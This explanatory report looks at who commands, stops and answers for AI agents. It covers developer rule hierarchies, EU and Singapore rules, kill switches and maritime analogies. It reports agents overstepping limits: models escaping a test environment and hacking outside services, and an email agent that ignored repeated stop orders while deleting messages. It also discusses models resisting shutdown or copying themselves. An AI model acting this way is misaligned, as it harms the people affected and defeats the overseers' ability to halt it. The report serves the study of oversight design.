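The company that made an AI agent's underlying model trains it to rank instructions by who gives them. No treaty puts one person in command of the agent, although maritime law does this for a ship. Separate laws, many of which do not apply yet, cover who should watch the agent and who pays for the damage it causes.

If a travel firm builds a booking agent on an OpenAI model and a customer asks the agent to rearrange a trip, OpenAI is the model developer, the travel firm is the deploying company, and the customer is the user. The main documents use different names for these parties, and "developer" and "operator" are easy to misread.

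| Party | OpenAI's term | Anthropic's term | EU AI Act's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Provider |
| Deploying company | Developer | Operator | Deployer, or provider if it markets the system as its own |
| User | User | User | No separate term |

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document that it also uses in training. The version of October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

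1. **Root:** fixed rules in the document itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the deploying company.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the product.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override, such as a preference for clean language when the user has asked for a pirate's voice.

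An instruction from a higher level overrides one from a lower level. If the travel firm has limited the agent to partner hotels and the customer asks for another hotel, the agent should follow the firm. When two instructions come from the same level, the later one prevails, so a customer who asks for a window seat and then an aisle seat should get the aisle seat. Web pages, quoted text and the output of tools have no authority of their own. If a hotel's website contains a hidden instruction to send the site the customer's card number, the agent should ignore it.

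The model may refuse an instruction that conflicts with a higher one. Most root rules prohibit things such as helping to build weapons, and if two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The model has much less room to refuse an instruction because it disagrees with it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result.

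The 2025 version also covers agents that work alone for long periods. The agent and the user should agree on a scope for the task, including a shutdown time. When the agent stops, its sub-agents should stop too, unless that would cause obvious and significant harm.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It wants models to use judgement where their instructions run out while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. The main addition on command is a section on human oversight. According to Cornelißen's summary in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring,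 correction or shutdown. It should also report signs that someone has compromised its oversight, and not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

The model may still object to an instruction. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can warn them that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Mowshowitz notes that the same approach applies to instructions from companies that deploy the model and from OpenAI.

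A user can now explicitly switch off the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, because the principle has moved from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although he reports a view that it makes no practical difference. Under a new root-level rule, which partly offsets this loosening, the model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

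OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. Training can lag behind a new version of the document or accidentally teach the opposite of what OpenAI intended, and it cannot cover every situation. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model will follow the instruction that should prevail under the chain of command.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document that relies more on judgement than on rank. Its stated aim is for Claude to combine good values with skill at the job, like a decent person who is also an excellent professional. Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the companies that deploy it), then to users, though this order is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them, and Claude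 should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

Claude has more freedom to refuse than OpenAI's models. It can decline, as a conscientious objector, to work on a project it finds morally abhorrent, even if Anthropic gives the order. However, if an appropriate principal (a party entitled to instruct it) tries to halt an action or pause the model entirely, Claude may object openly but should not lie, sabotage the work or try to copy itself elsewhere to avoid this. If the parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

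A customer of the travel firm is an appropriate principal for stopping their own booking, but not for pausing the model for everyone else. Someone who has stolen the model is not an appropriate principal at all. In that case, Anthropic wants Claude to withdraw its help and become passive, without resisting shutdown.

The Anthropic document also says that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Asking before every step would make an agent useless, but it might ask only twice a day if it paused just before deleting things.

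The two companies differ on when a model may refuse, but largely agree that it should not resist being stopped. Each wrote its own rules and gave itself the highest rank. A deploying company that dislikes this order of authority can choose another model, but it cannot give itself the highest rank.

### What the law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act splits human oversight between two parties, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in critical infrastructure. Under article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

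Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The supervisor's "authority" comes from the employer, and neither article protects a supervisor from a manager who wants the system kept running.

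Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support measures in place first. Systems already on the market will mostly be exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly.

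Many agents will fall outside both articles. The travel firm's booking agent is probably not high-risk, and the Act does not count someone who uses an agent privately as a deployer. The Act also gives injured people no claim for compensation, so they have to rely on contracts, negligence law or the EU's new product liability rules, which help individuals more than businesses.

Singapore launched a framework specifically for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the framework, organisations should limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can reach, and should define checkpoints at which a human must approve. The framework also covers user training and technical controls, such as testing and lists of permitted services.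 Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A firm that ignores the framework may find its conduct harder to defend after an accident.

In the United States, a congressional discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The draft has one Republican backer, and Congress has not passed it or either of the two other major proposals on frontier AI. Lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Under a narrower California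 rule, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The words "third parties" would exclude many cases. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Liability under the draft would seem to fit that incident well, since the victims had no part in the test. But a user whose own agent deletes their files is not obviously a third party, and would probably still depend on the terms of service.

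### Approving, interrupting and leaving agents alone

Many agents can ask for permission before each action, but users often switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two human messages), compared with about 5% for new users. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can withhold approval instead. With experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

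| Claude Code, early 2026 | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

It is less clear how closely they watch. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people watch a screen of commands for that long. On the most complex tasks, the agent paused to ask a question more than twice as often as a human interrupted it. This is reassuring for cases where the agent detects that it is uncertain, but not for cases where it is confidently wrong.

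These figures come from one company's product, whose users are mostly programmers and can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of their code. They also predate several generations of more capable models. A count of interruptions does not separate necessary interruptions from needless ones, so it cannot show whether intervening reduced harm.

### The agent that kept deleting email

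In February 2026, Summer Yue found that she could not use her phone to stop an AI agent. Her job, as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's computer, connects a language model to accounts such as email, and takes instructions through a chat app.

Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well enough to gain her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. By her account, the agent lost that instruction during "context compaction" (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it replaces older parts of a long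 conversation with a summary. The summary evidently left out her instruction.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and described its screenshot, which showed the agent running commands to search the inbox and trash messages. The agent labelled one step a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She then repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it carried on.

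"I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote. Her attempts to stop the agent through chat had failed, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer running the agent, and terminated it there.

The number of emails lost is uncertain, because the published accounts all rely on Yue's own posts. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands of messages vanished, a figure no other account supports. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

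The agent's memory loss explains why the deletions began, but not why the stop messages failed. The messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its run, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. The difference matters for fixing the software, but in both cases Yue's order had to pass through the agent she was trying to stop. Ending the program on the Mac mini did not require the agent to read anything.

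Nobody disputed that Yue was in charge. She was the user, she ran the software herself, and her stop messages came after her original request, so they would have prevailed under OpenAI's chain of command. But she had no working way to enforce them from where she was. She could have given the agent read-only access to her mail, which would have kept it from deleting anything even if it forgot every instruction she gave it.

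### Halting every job at once

A model developer can build a way to stop its models without relying on them to comply. *Control Room* describes the system OpenAI now has for its research computers. The system, also called Control Room, tracks every job in which a model produces output, including agents in training and testing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It should keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, the models' output stops too.

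After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. When Fortune reported this on 18 August, the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, were still on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Training now takes place without internet access, and if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In that case, software decides to halt the job under a rule that people set beforehand.

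The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and reach that decision. An agent that issues one command per second could issue 35 more in that time. Halting a model's output also may not stop programs the model has already started on another machine. Even so, 35 seconds is impressive for a system that covers a whole research operation.

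Control Room would not have helped her, however, because it covers OpenAI's research infrastructure and her agent ran at home. The rule that everything stops if the controller fails also suits research better than customer service. Halting an experiment usually wastes time and money, but if the travel firm's agent halts between cancelling one flight and booking the next, the customer has no flight.

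### Who decides, who can act and who answers

| Party | What it decides | How it can act | How it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The fixed rules and the order of authority | Retrains the model, or cuts off access to a model it hosts | Fines from regulators, and claims under contract, negligence or product law |
| Deploying company | The agent's purpose, tools and limits | Changes permissions or shuts the service down | Often the first party a customer sues |
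| User | The task, within those limits | Sends instructions, presses stop, or ends the program on their own computer | Liable for careless use, and often bears their own loss |
| Agent | The steps that nobody else has specified, and some refusals | Acts directly through its tools, faster than anyone else | Cannot own money or go to prison |

A company cannot shift blame to its AI agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Blame was easy to assign in that case because one company ran the website and sold the ticket, but it is harder when several firms contribute. In summer 2026 a Meta model under development hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to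 Rep. Lieu's office. Meta had built the model, but the testing company had left internet access open.

When a user wants an agent to stop, both the user and the deploying company can claim command. Suppose the travel firm has told its agent to finish any rebooking it starts, and the customer types "stop" after the agent has cancelled the old flight. If rank alone decides, the firm's instruction prevails under OpenAI's rules, but the new provision against evading shutdown supports the customer. Finishing might well be better for the customer, but they may have typed "stop" because the agent was about to book the wrong city.

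The model developer and the deploying company may also disagree over whether the agent should run at all. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can halt it even during the deploying company's busiest hour, before any dispute over the contract is resolved. If the deploying company runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, the developer cannot halt it but may still face a claim over a defect.

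Conflicts arise most easily between two people at the same level. Suppose a supervisor tells an office agent to stop, and ten seconds later a colleague in the same chat tells it to continue. Both are users, so under OpenAI's rule the later message prevails and the agent resumes. If the deploying company wants the supervisor's stop to hold, it has to rank the two users itself, preferably in the software that passes messages to the model, where compaction cannot erase the ranking.

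## Maritime rules that carry over to AI agents

Suppose one supervisor is watching 40 AI agents work overnight at a telephone company. At 3.05 one agent starts moving the records of two million customers from an old database to a new one, in 200 batches of 10,000 that take 90 seconds each. At 5.35, halfway through, the supervisor notices that the latest records to arrive have no addresses, and orders the agent to stop. The agent replies that stopping now will corrupt the records. The supervisor's shift ends at 6.00.

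The agent and its supervisor may both be right, because each further batch may lose another 10,000 addresses, while a sudden stop may leave some customers' records split between the two databases. A maritime rule helps here only if the condition that makes it work at sea also holds for the agent.

Most authors who apply ship law to AI discuss whom to sue, how to register agents and who should pay. They don't apply the MASS Code's rules on command, envelopes, handover or fallback to AI agents, so applying those rules to the database is an inference from how the rules work at sea.

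### Who decides at 5.35

A ship has one master at a time so that someone can decide soon enough to act. The rule requires that everyone know who the master is and that the ship be a single object. The first condition is easy to meet with agents, but the second is harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that asks an agent to improve its internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI asks who used a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist.

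The telephone company can avoid counting agents by assigning command over a task. Whoever supervises the database move then commands every program the agent starts for that task, and makes the decision at 5.35. The agent's warning gives the supervisor information, as the mates' calls did for the captain of El Faro, but it does not suspend the order. The supervisor should still consider the warning and may let the current batch finish.

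A manager who needs the new database by 8.00 may argue with the supervisor but should not be able to reverse the order. At sea, a treaty provides that protection. A company using agents would have to write it into its own rules, which it could change at any time. Many agents also have no separate supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents typically ask their users for approval, so the person who wants the job finished also oversees it, as if a ship's charterer also commanded it.

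Naming one supervisor per task does not limit how many tasks that person has. A supervisor who divides an hour equally among the 40 agents can give each one 90 seconds of attention, and from 5.35 one agent needs all of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how air traffic controllers watch their own sectors and may immediately override or ignore an AI system's recommendation. Shift supervisors track the controllers' workload across several sectors and can redistribute it. The telephone company would need a colleague on call who could take over the other 39 agents.

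The company's agents may also interfere with each other, for instance if a second one is sending invoices from the same database. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) asks what the chain of command is when an organisation's own agents conflict. Under paragraph 16.3.2 of the IMO text, a navigation system should coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands. The company could prevent such conflicts by letting only one agent at a time change a customer's record.

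### Limits and plans set the evening before

A written operational envelope lets everyone know when a ship has left the conditions for which an administration approved it. Someone or something has to notice, so each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its own limits. Software can check which databases an agent opens, how many records it changes and how long it runs, but it is much harder to check whether the agent has misunderstood the task. The agent that lost the addresses, for example, was working in the right database and had permission to use it.

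The envelope therefore needs to limit results as well as access. The company could set the software to pause the job whenever more than ten customers in a batch lose an address that the old database contains. The move would then have stopped after the first bad batch, even if the supervisor had not checked it.

Blycha and colleagues object that controls written by the deploying company alone may determine what an agent can access but do not establish the authority under which it acts. They propose a legal registry with machine-readable rules, which is their own architecture and one the paper promotes. The objection matters little while the company owns both databases, but much more when its agent enters another firm's systems.

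The supervisor also approves the agents' plans in the evening, and lets the agents make small deviations on their own, as a ship's navigation system does. If 40 agents each took one action a minute and asked before every action, the supervisor would receive a request every 1.5 seconds. Asking only about changes of plan, at two per agent in an eight-hour night, would reduce that to one request every six minutes on average.

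The division depends on telling a deviation from a new plan. A ship's deviation can be measured in metres. Data work has no such scale, and the best substitute is probably whether the company can easily undo the step. The agent could then retry a failed batch or slow down without approval, but would need approval to skip a check, write to a different server or delete the old database. Some steps would still be hard to classify. For example, if the agent fills the blank addresses with guesses from old invoices, the company can undo this only if somebody notices.

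### Two ways to stop the move

An independent override works even if the system it controls has failed, provided it reaches the controls by another route. Such a route is possible for agents whenever the deploying company controls the computer or the accounts they use. Summer Yue could reach her email agent this way only at the computer itself. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to an isolated part of a computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. The telephone company needs only to withdraw the agent's access, and the database will then reject further changes whatever the agent does.

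But the agent warned about an immediate cut, so the supervisor needs two controls. One cuts off access at once. The other stops the move at the end of the current batch. This one doesn't have to rely on the agent either, if separate software releases the batches and can stop releasing them. Waiting for the batch to finish means at most 90 more seconds and 10,000 more addresses moved.

Whether the agent's warning is true depends on how the company prepared the move. In a fallback state, the work must be able to wait without getting worse. Databases have long supported this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. If each batch is a transaction, cutting off the agent undoes the unfinished batch and leaves the rest intact. If the old database also stays in service until someone approves the switch, customers will notice nothing.

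Without these preparations, the warning may well be true, and the supervisor would have the right to decide but no good option. Da Luz fears this "capability gap" for remote masters. Even with the preparations, the supervisor should not have to rely on the agent's account of the state of the records. The database keeps its own list of unfinished transactions, which the supervisor's screen can show directly.

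Testing the fallback costs less than it would at sea. The company can copy the database, interrupt the agent at 200 random moments and inspect the records each time. If none of the interruptions corrupts a record, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such interruptions would (roughly 3 divided by 200). This estimate holds only for conditions like those in the test, and a live database may behave differently because customers are changing their addresses.

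An engineer should also know how to complete the move without the agent, just as a ship should, under the same paragraph 16.3.2, be able to operate safely by other means if its navigation system fails. Some work can't be paused partway. An agent that pays invoices can stop before the next payment, but it can't suspend one that has already left the bank.

### The shift change at six

By 6.00 the move has stopped and a new supervisor arrives to take over. A positive handover gives the new supervisor time to understand the situation before taking control, but spending even one minute on each of the 40 agents would take 40 minutes. The supervisors could instead transfer the routine agents from a list and discuss only the exceptions.

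The supervisors could also split the handover, as a control centre can pass one ship's alerts to another desk. The outgoing supervisor could hand over 39 agents and keep command of the database until an engineer arrives. The screen would show each supervisor's name beside the tasks they command. If the incoming supervisor takes over the database too, the briefing should cover the missing addresses, the stop order, the agent's warning and what has been undone.

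A stop order to an agent is easier to lose than one to a ship's engine, because it may exist only as a message in a conversation. If the new supervisor sends all 40 agents a routine instruction at 6.05 to carry on working, the stopped agent would restart the move, because under OpenAI's rule the later message prevails. The company should therefore record the stop in software outside the agent and require the current supervisor to lift it explicitly for that task.

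Under paragraph 13.4.4, abnormal situations that concern more than one ship should count as alarms. This rule suits agents particularly well because forty of them may all run on the same model. If a second agent starts losing data, the new supervisor should hear an alarm instead of finding the fault in a list.

### Certificates and logs

The IMO approach is to certify both the ship and its control centre, and to test them together in the first survey, because a master's ability to intervene depends as much on the control centre as on the ship. This requires a fairly stable arrangement to certify and an authority that can refuse certification, and AI agents often lack both. A ship's Concept of Operations should be re-evaluated after a software change. By analogy, a new model, or a 41st agent added to a tested group of 40, should prompt a new test. With several new models a year, these tests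 would be frequent.

Agents also have no flag State to issue or withdraw a certificate. The company, a large customer or an insurer could still apply a limited version of the rule by staging faults in two agents at once and checking that the supervisor stops both in time. The Code also allows provisional certificates, which limit a ship to testing in a stated area for a stated period. A new model could likewise spend its first month working only on copies of customer data.

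Logs transfer more easily because an agent's commands are already digital. In da Luz's reading, a ship's records should show what happened and whether anyone could realistically have intervened. The company's log would need to include the plan and who approved it, the order at 5.35, the agent's warning, what the supervisor's screen displayed, and who later lifted the stop. The agent should not be able to alter any of this. Its explanation of why it dropped the addresses is weaker evidence than the commands it issued.

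The log must also identify copies that existed only briefly. AI Frontiers describes a workshop's design for a third-party registry that gives each agent an identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier ties the agent to a responsible person without revealing who that is, and it should work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The Code's 30-day minimum for keeping data would be too short here, because some customers may discover the error only when a quarterly bill fails to arrive.

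### Suing an agent as if it were a ship

According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. Customers harmed by the lost addresses therefore know whom to sue. There is a case for treating an agent like a ship only when nobody can find its owner.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Ships once raised a similar problem, since their owners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies. Maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, in an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). A court can arrest the ship and sell it if the owner does not appear and pay. On this model, a court could seize an agent's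 money or "arrest" its software. Agents might have to register before doing business, so that a court could also revoke their registration.

English procedure suggests that AI systems could have legal duties without being legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) lists the ship, a defendant that is not a person, among the templates for placing duties on AI systems. It says that not all of these templates would work, and favours those with separate assets and a supervisory body that gives authorisation in advance.

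Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) object in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that suing a thing does not treat it as responsible. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court gained power over the casks regardless of who owned them, without holding the wine responsible. They see the procedure as a way to reach absent or unknown owners. This weakens the argument for treating AI agents as legal persons, but a court could still seize an agent's assets without treating it as a person.

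A more practical difficulty is that software can be copied. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and can be in only one place, but arrested software is worth little if a copy is running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, and they want registration to make this costly. Arbel and colleagues would instead create "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. The law would recognise an A-corp's act only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which could be traced to the owners. They also expect AI systems to share control of an A-corp only with other systems that have the same goals, but this prediction about incentives is much less certain than the link to an owner.

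Scholars also dispute the history behind the analogy. Leibo and colleagues attribute the ship's legal status to practical necessity. The legal scholar Ela Leshem argues that nineteenth-century American judges drew on the way literature and culture already personified ships (abstract in Ernst 2026, *Leshem on Ships as Legal Persons*). If she is right, the doctrine's survival is weaker evidence that lawmakers can create a useful legal person whenever they need one.

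The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan would apply rules for ships to AI agents without making the agents legal persons. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), bare personhood would provide "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". Corporations, temple idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Rajagopalan combines six requirements from the rules for ships, aircraft and road vehicles: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and suspension. This is the more convincing way to apply maritime rules to AI agents, because each requirement helps to find a responsible human or stop the activity.

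Registration still depends on someone turning away unregistered agents, as ports can turn away unregistered ships. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) noted that registration systems for agents were missing. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, points out that anyone can run an OpenClaw agent on their own machine with any model, possibly one that several people have modified. Banks and cloud providers could refuse to serve unregistered agents, but that would not stop an agent that runs on a home computer and needs neither.

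None of these sources draws on pilotage, so applying it to AI agents is also an inference. *Master / Pilot Relationship* (Quick, 2021) explains that port States use pilotage to protect their ports from ships. A firm that hosts the new database could likewise insist that its own engineer direct the final switch. The telephone company's supervisor would keep the right to call off the switch, as a master may take back the conduct of a ship from a pilot.

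### Who insures an agent

Compulsory insurance, an idea taken from the pollution treaties, pays victims even when the owner has no money, but only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in several kinds of business policy, and that AIG and Great American followed. Insurers have little useful claims history for agents, and losses result partly from design choices rather than chance. The companies with the weakest safeguards are the most eager to buy cover. Cyber policies usually cover data breaches but not an agent's decisions, so the telephone company may find no insurer that covers lost addresses.

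Shipowners faced a similar refusal in the nineteenth century and from 1855 formed mutual clubs, whose members share each other's large claims. Twelve such clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Afroze proposes similar pools for companies that build or deploy AI, with compulsory membership above a threshold such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. A pool would pay victims without requiring proof of fault, then recover the money from negligent members. The first pools would cover finance, healthcare and human resources, so they would not include the telephone company.

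Pooling works best when members suffer their losses at different times. Storms sink a few ships at a time, but a faulty update to a popular model could affect most of a pool's members at once. Afroze partly addresses this by adding a layer in which the pools for different sectors share losses between 50 and 500 million dollars and buy reinsurance above that. Sharing across sectors helps less if the sectors all use the same model.

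*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes incentives instead of compulsion. Owners who registered their agents would gain legal protections, and full registration would require a surety bond, which guarantees payment if the owner defaults. Insurers could use the registry's data to set premiums. A voluntary scheme may be easier to start than a compulsory one, but it would probably miss the owners least able to pay a claim, whom compulsory insurance is meant to reach.

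Those who accept such duties usually receive limited liability in return. Leibo and colleagues borrow the idea from Roman law, which let an owner give a slave a separate business fund and owe no more than it contained. An agent has no tonnage to base a limit on, so the law would need another measure, perhaps the number of records the agent can change. Any cap leaves the victim with part of a large loss, as happened to the tanker's owner in the bay, so a cap is hard to justify unless insurance covers liability up to its full amount.

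### The rules side by side

| Rule | Does it transfer? | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named human in command | Fully | Command covers the task and every sub-agent working on it | Inference |
| Protection from the Company | Partly | The deploying company binds its own managers | Inference |
| Written operational envelope | Partly | Software can measure the limits, including limits on results | Inference |
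| Approval only for changes of plan | Partly | The company can tell in advance which steps it could undo | Inference |
| Independent override | Fully | The company controls the machine or the accounts the agent uses | Inference, with an existing product in Blycha and colleagues |
| Positive handover | Fully | Software outside the agent holds the supervisor's name and any stop order | Inference |
| Tested fallback state | Partly | The work can pause without getting worse | Inference |
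| Certified control centre | Partly | Someone repeats the test after each change and can refuse approval | Inference |
| Logs of who decided | Fully | The agent cannot alter them, and they identify short-lived copies | Inference, with an identifier from AI Frontiers |
| Pilotage | Partly | The owner of the other system can refuse entry | Inference |
| Registration | Partly | Banks, cloud providers or others turn away unregistered agents | Marginal Revolution, Leibo and colleagues, Werbach |
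| Arresting the machine itself | Not at present | A court could seize the only copy, or assets the agent cannot replace | Leibo and colleagues |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | Insurers or mutual pools can bear many claims at once | Afroze |
| Limited liability | Partly | Insurance covers the full amount of the cap | Leibo and colleagues for the fund, inference for the condition |

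## Where the maritime model fails for AI agents

The telephone company can copy a ship's rules on command, logs and stop controls, but six of the circumstances that made those rules work are missing or much weaker for AI agents. Some of the six are easier to replace than others.

### The best view, without the licence or the danger

Maritime law could give the ship's master final command without deciding which reason for doing so mattered most, because the reasons usually all applied to the same person. The master had a good view of the danger, held a licence, risked dying with the ship and could face a court afterwards. An agent moving customer records may understand a problem better than its supervisor, because it has processed a million records and the supervisor has looked at perhaps twenty. But the agent has no licence to lose, is in no danger and cannot pay a fine. The agent should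 therefore decide whether to continue if command follows knowledge, but the supervisor should decide if it follows accountability.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a small case in which it is better for command to depend on who knows what. A person wants an AI assistant's help deleting some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused scores 0.

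| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse version 1 and agree to version 2, which gives an average score of 1. If the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes not asking, even though it has the same aims as the person and the person never reasons badly.

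Officers on ships have long reported to a master who decides. An assistant could likewise tell the person what it knows and leave the decision to them. Garber and colleagues prove that the person can take every decision without loss if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, which would take only one word in the file example. But they also found cases in which limited communication makes it best for the assistant to defer less often.

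An agent that has processed a million records has to summarise them for its supervisor, and what it leaves out may determine the supervisor's decision. A ship's mate also summarises, but has a personal reason to do it well, since a mate who does it badly may lose a licence or drown. The agent faces neither risk. The telephone company could partly make up for this by planting errors in a copy of the database and counting how many the agent reports, but this would test the agent's honesty and care only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

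### Work the supervisor cannot judge

A master who has made many turns behind tankers can watch a navigation system make one and tell whether it is a good one. The IMO text is meant to preserve this ability in remote operators ashore. Under paragraph 14.2.2.1, they should be at least as competent for their tasks as the international convention on seafarers' training requires.

The supervisor of an AI agent may lack comparable competence. Suppose that at 4.10 the agent rewrites the record-moving program to make it faster and asks the supervisor to approve 3,000 lines of new code. A supervisor who isn't a programmer can't judge the code, and a programmer might need the rest of the shift to read it. Either may approve a bad change or reject a good one, and a supervisor who often does both can cause more harm than they prevent.

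But masters have never been able to judge everything aboard. Few could rebuild the main engine, so they rely on a chief engineer and on whether the engine delivers the power they ask for. Similarly, the supervisor can rely on the automatic check for missing addresses instead of judging the code. That check would be enough for the database move.

Checking results works when they appear quickly and somebody knows how to measure them. It works badly for a security flaw that nobody exploits for two years, or for legal advice that the client can't assess. In those cases the company needs an equivalent of the chief engineer. If it gives that job to a second AI agent, the supervisor has to trust another specialist whose work they can't judge.

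### Thousands of actions before anyone understands the first

A ship's master typically needs three minutes to understand an emergency. In that time, an agent that takes one action per second takes 180 actions, and forty such agents take 7,200. A supervisor with 1,000 agents has less than 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Adding a second ship to a control centre may call for a review, but an agent can start a copy of itself before a supervisor has time to review it.

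Hiring more supervisors helps only if the agents go wrong at different times. A thousand agents that run on the same model may all misread the same instruction in the same second, whereas ships' masters are different people and seldom all make the same mistake at once.

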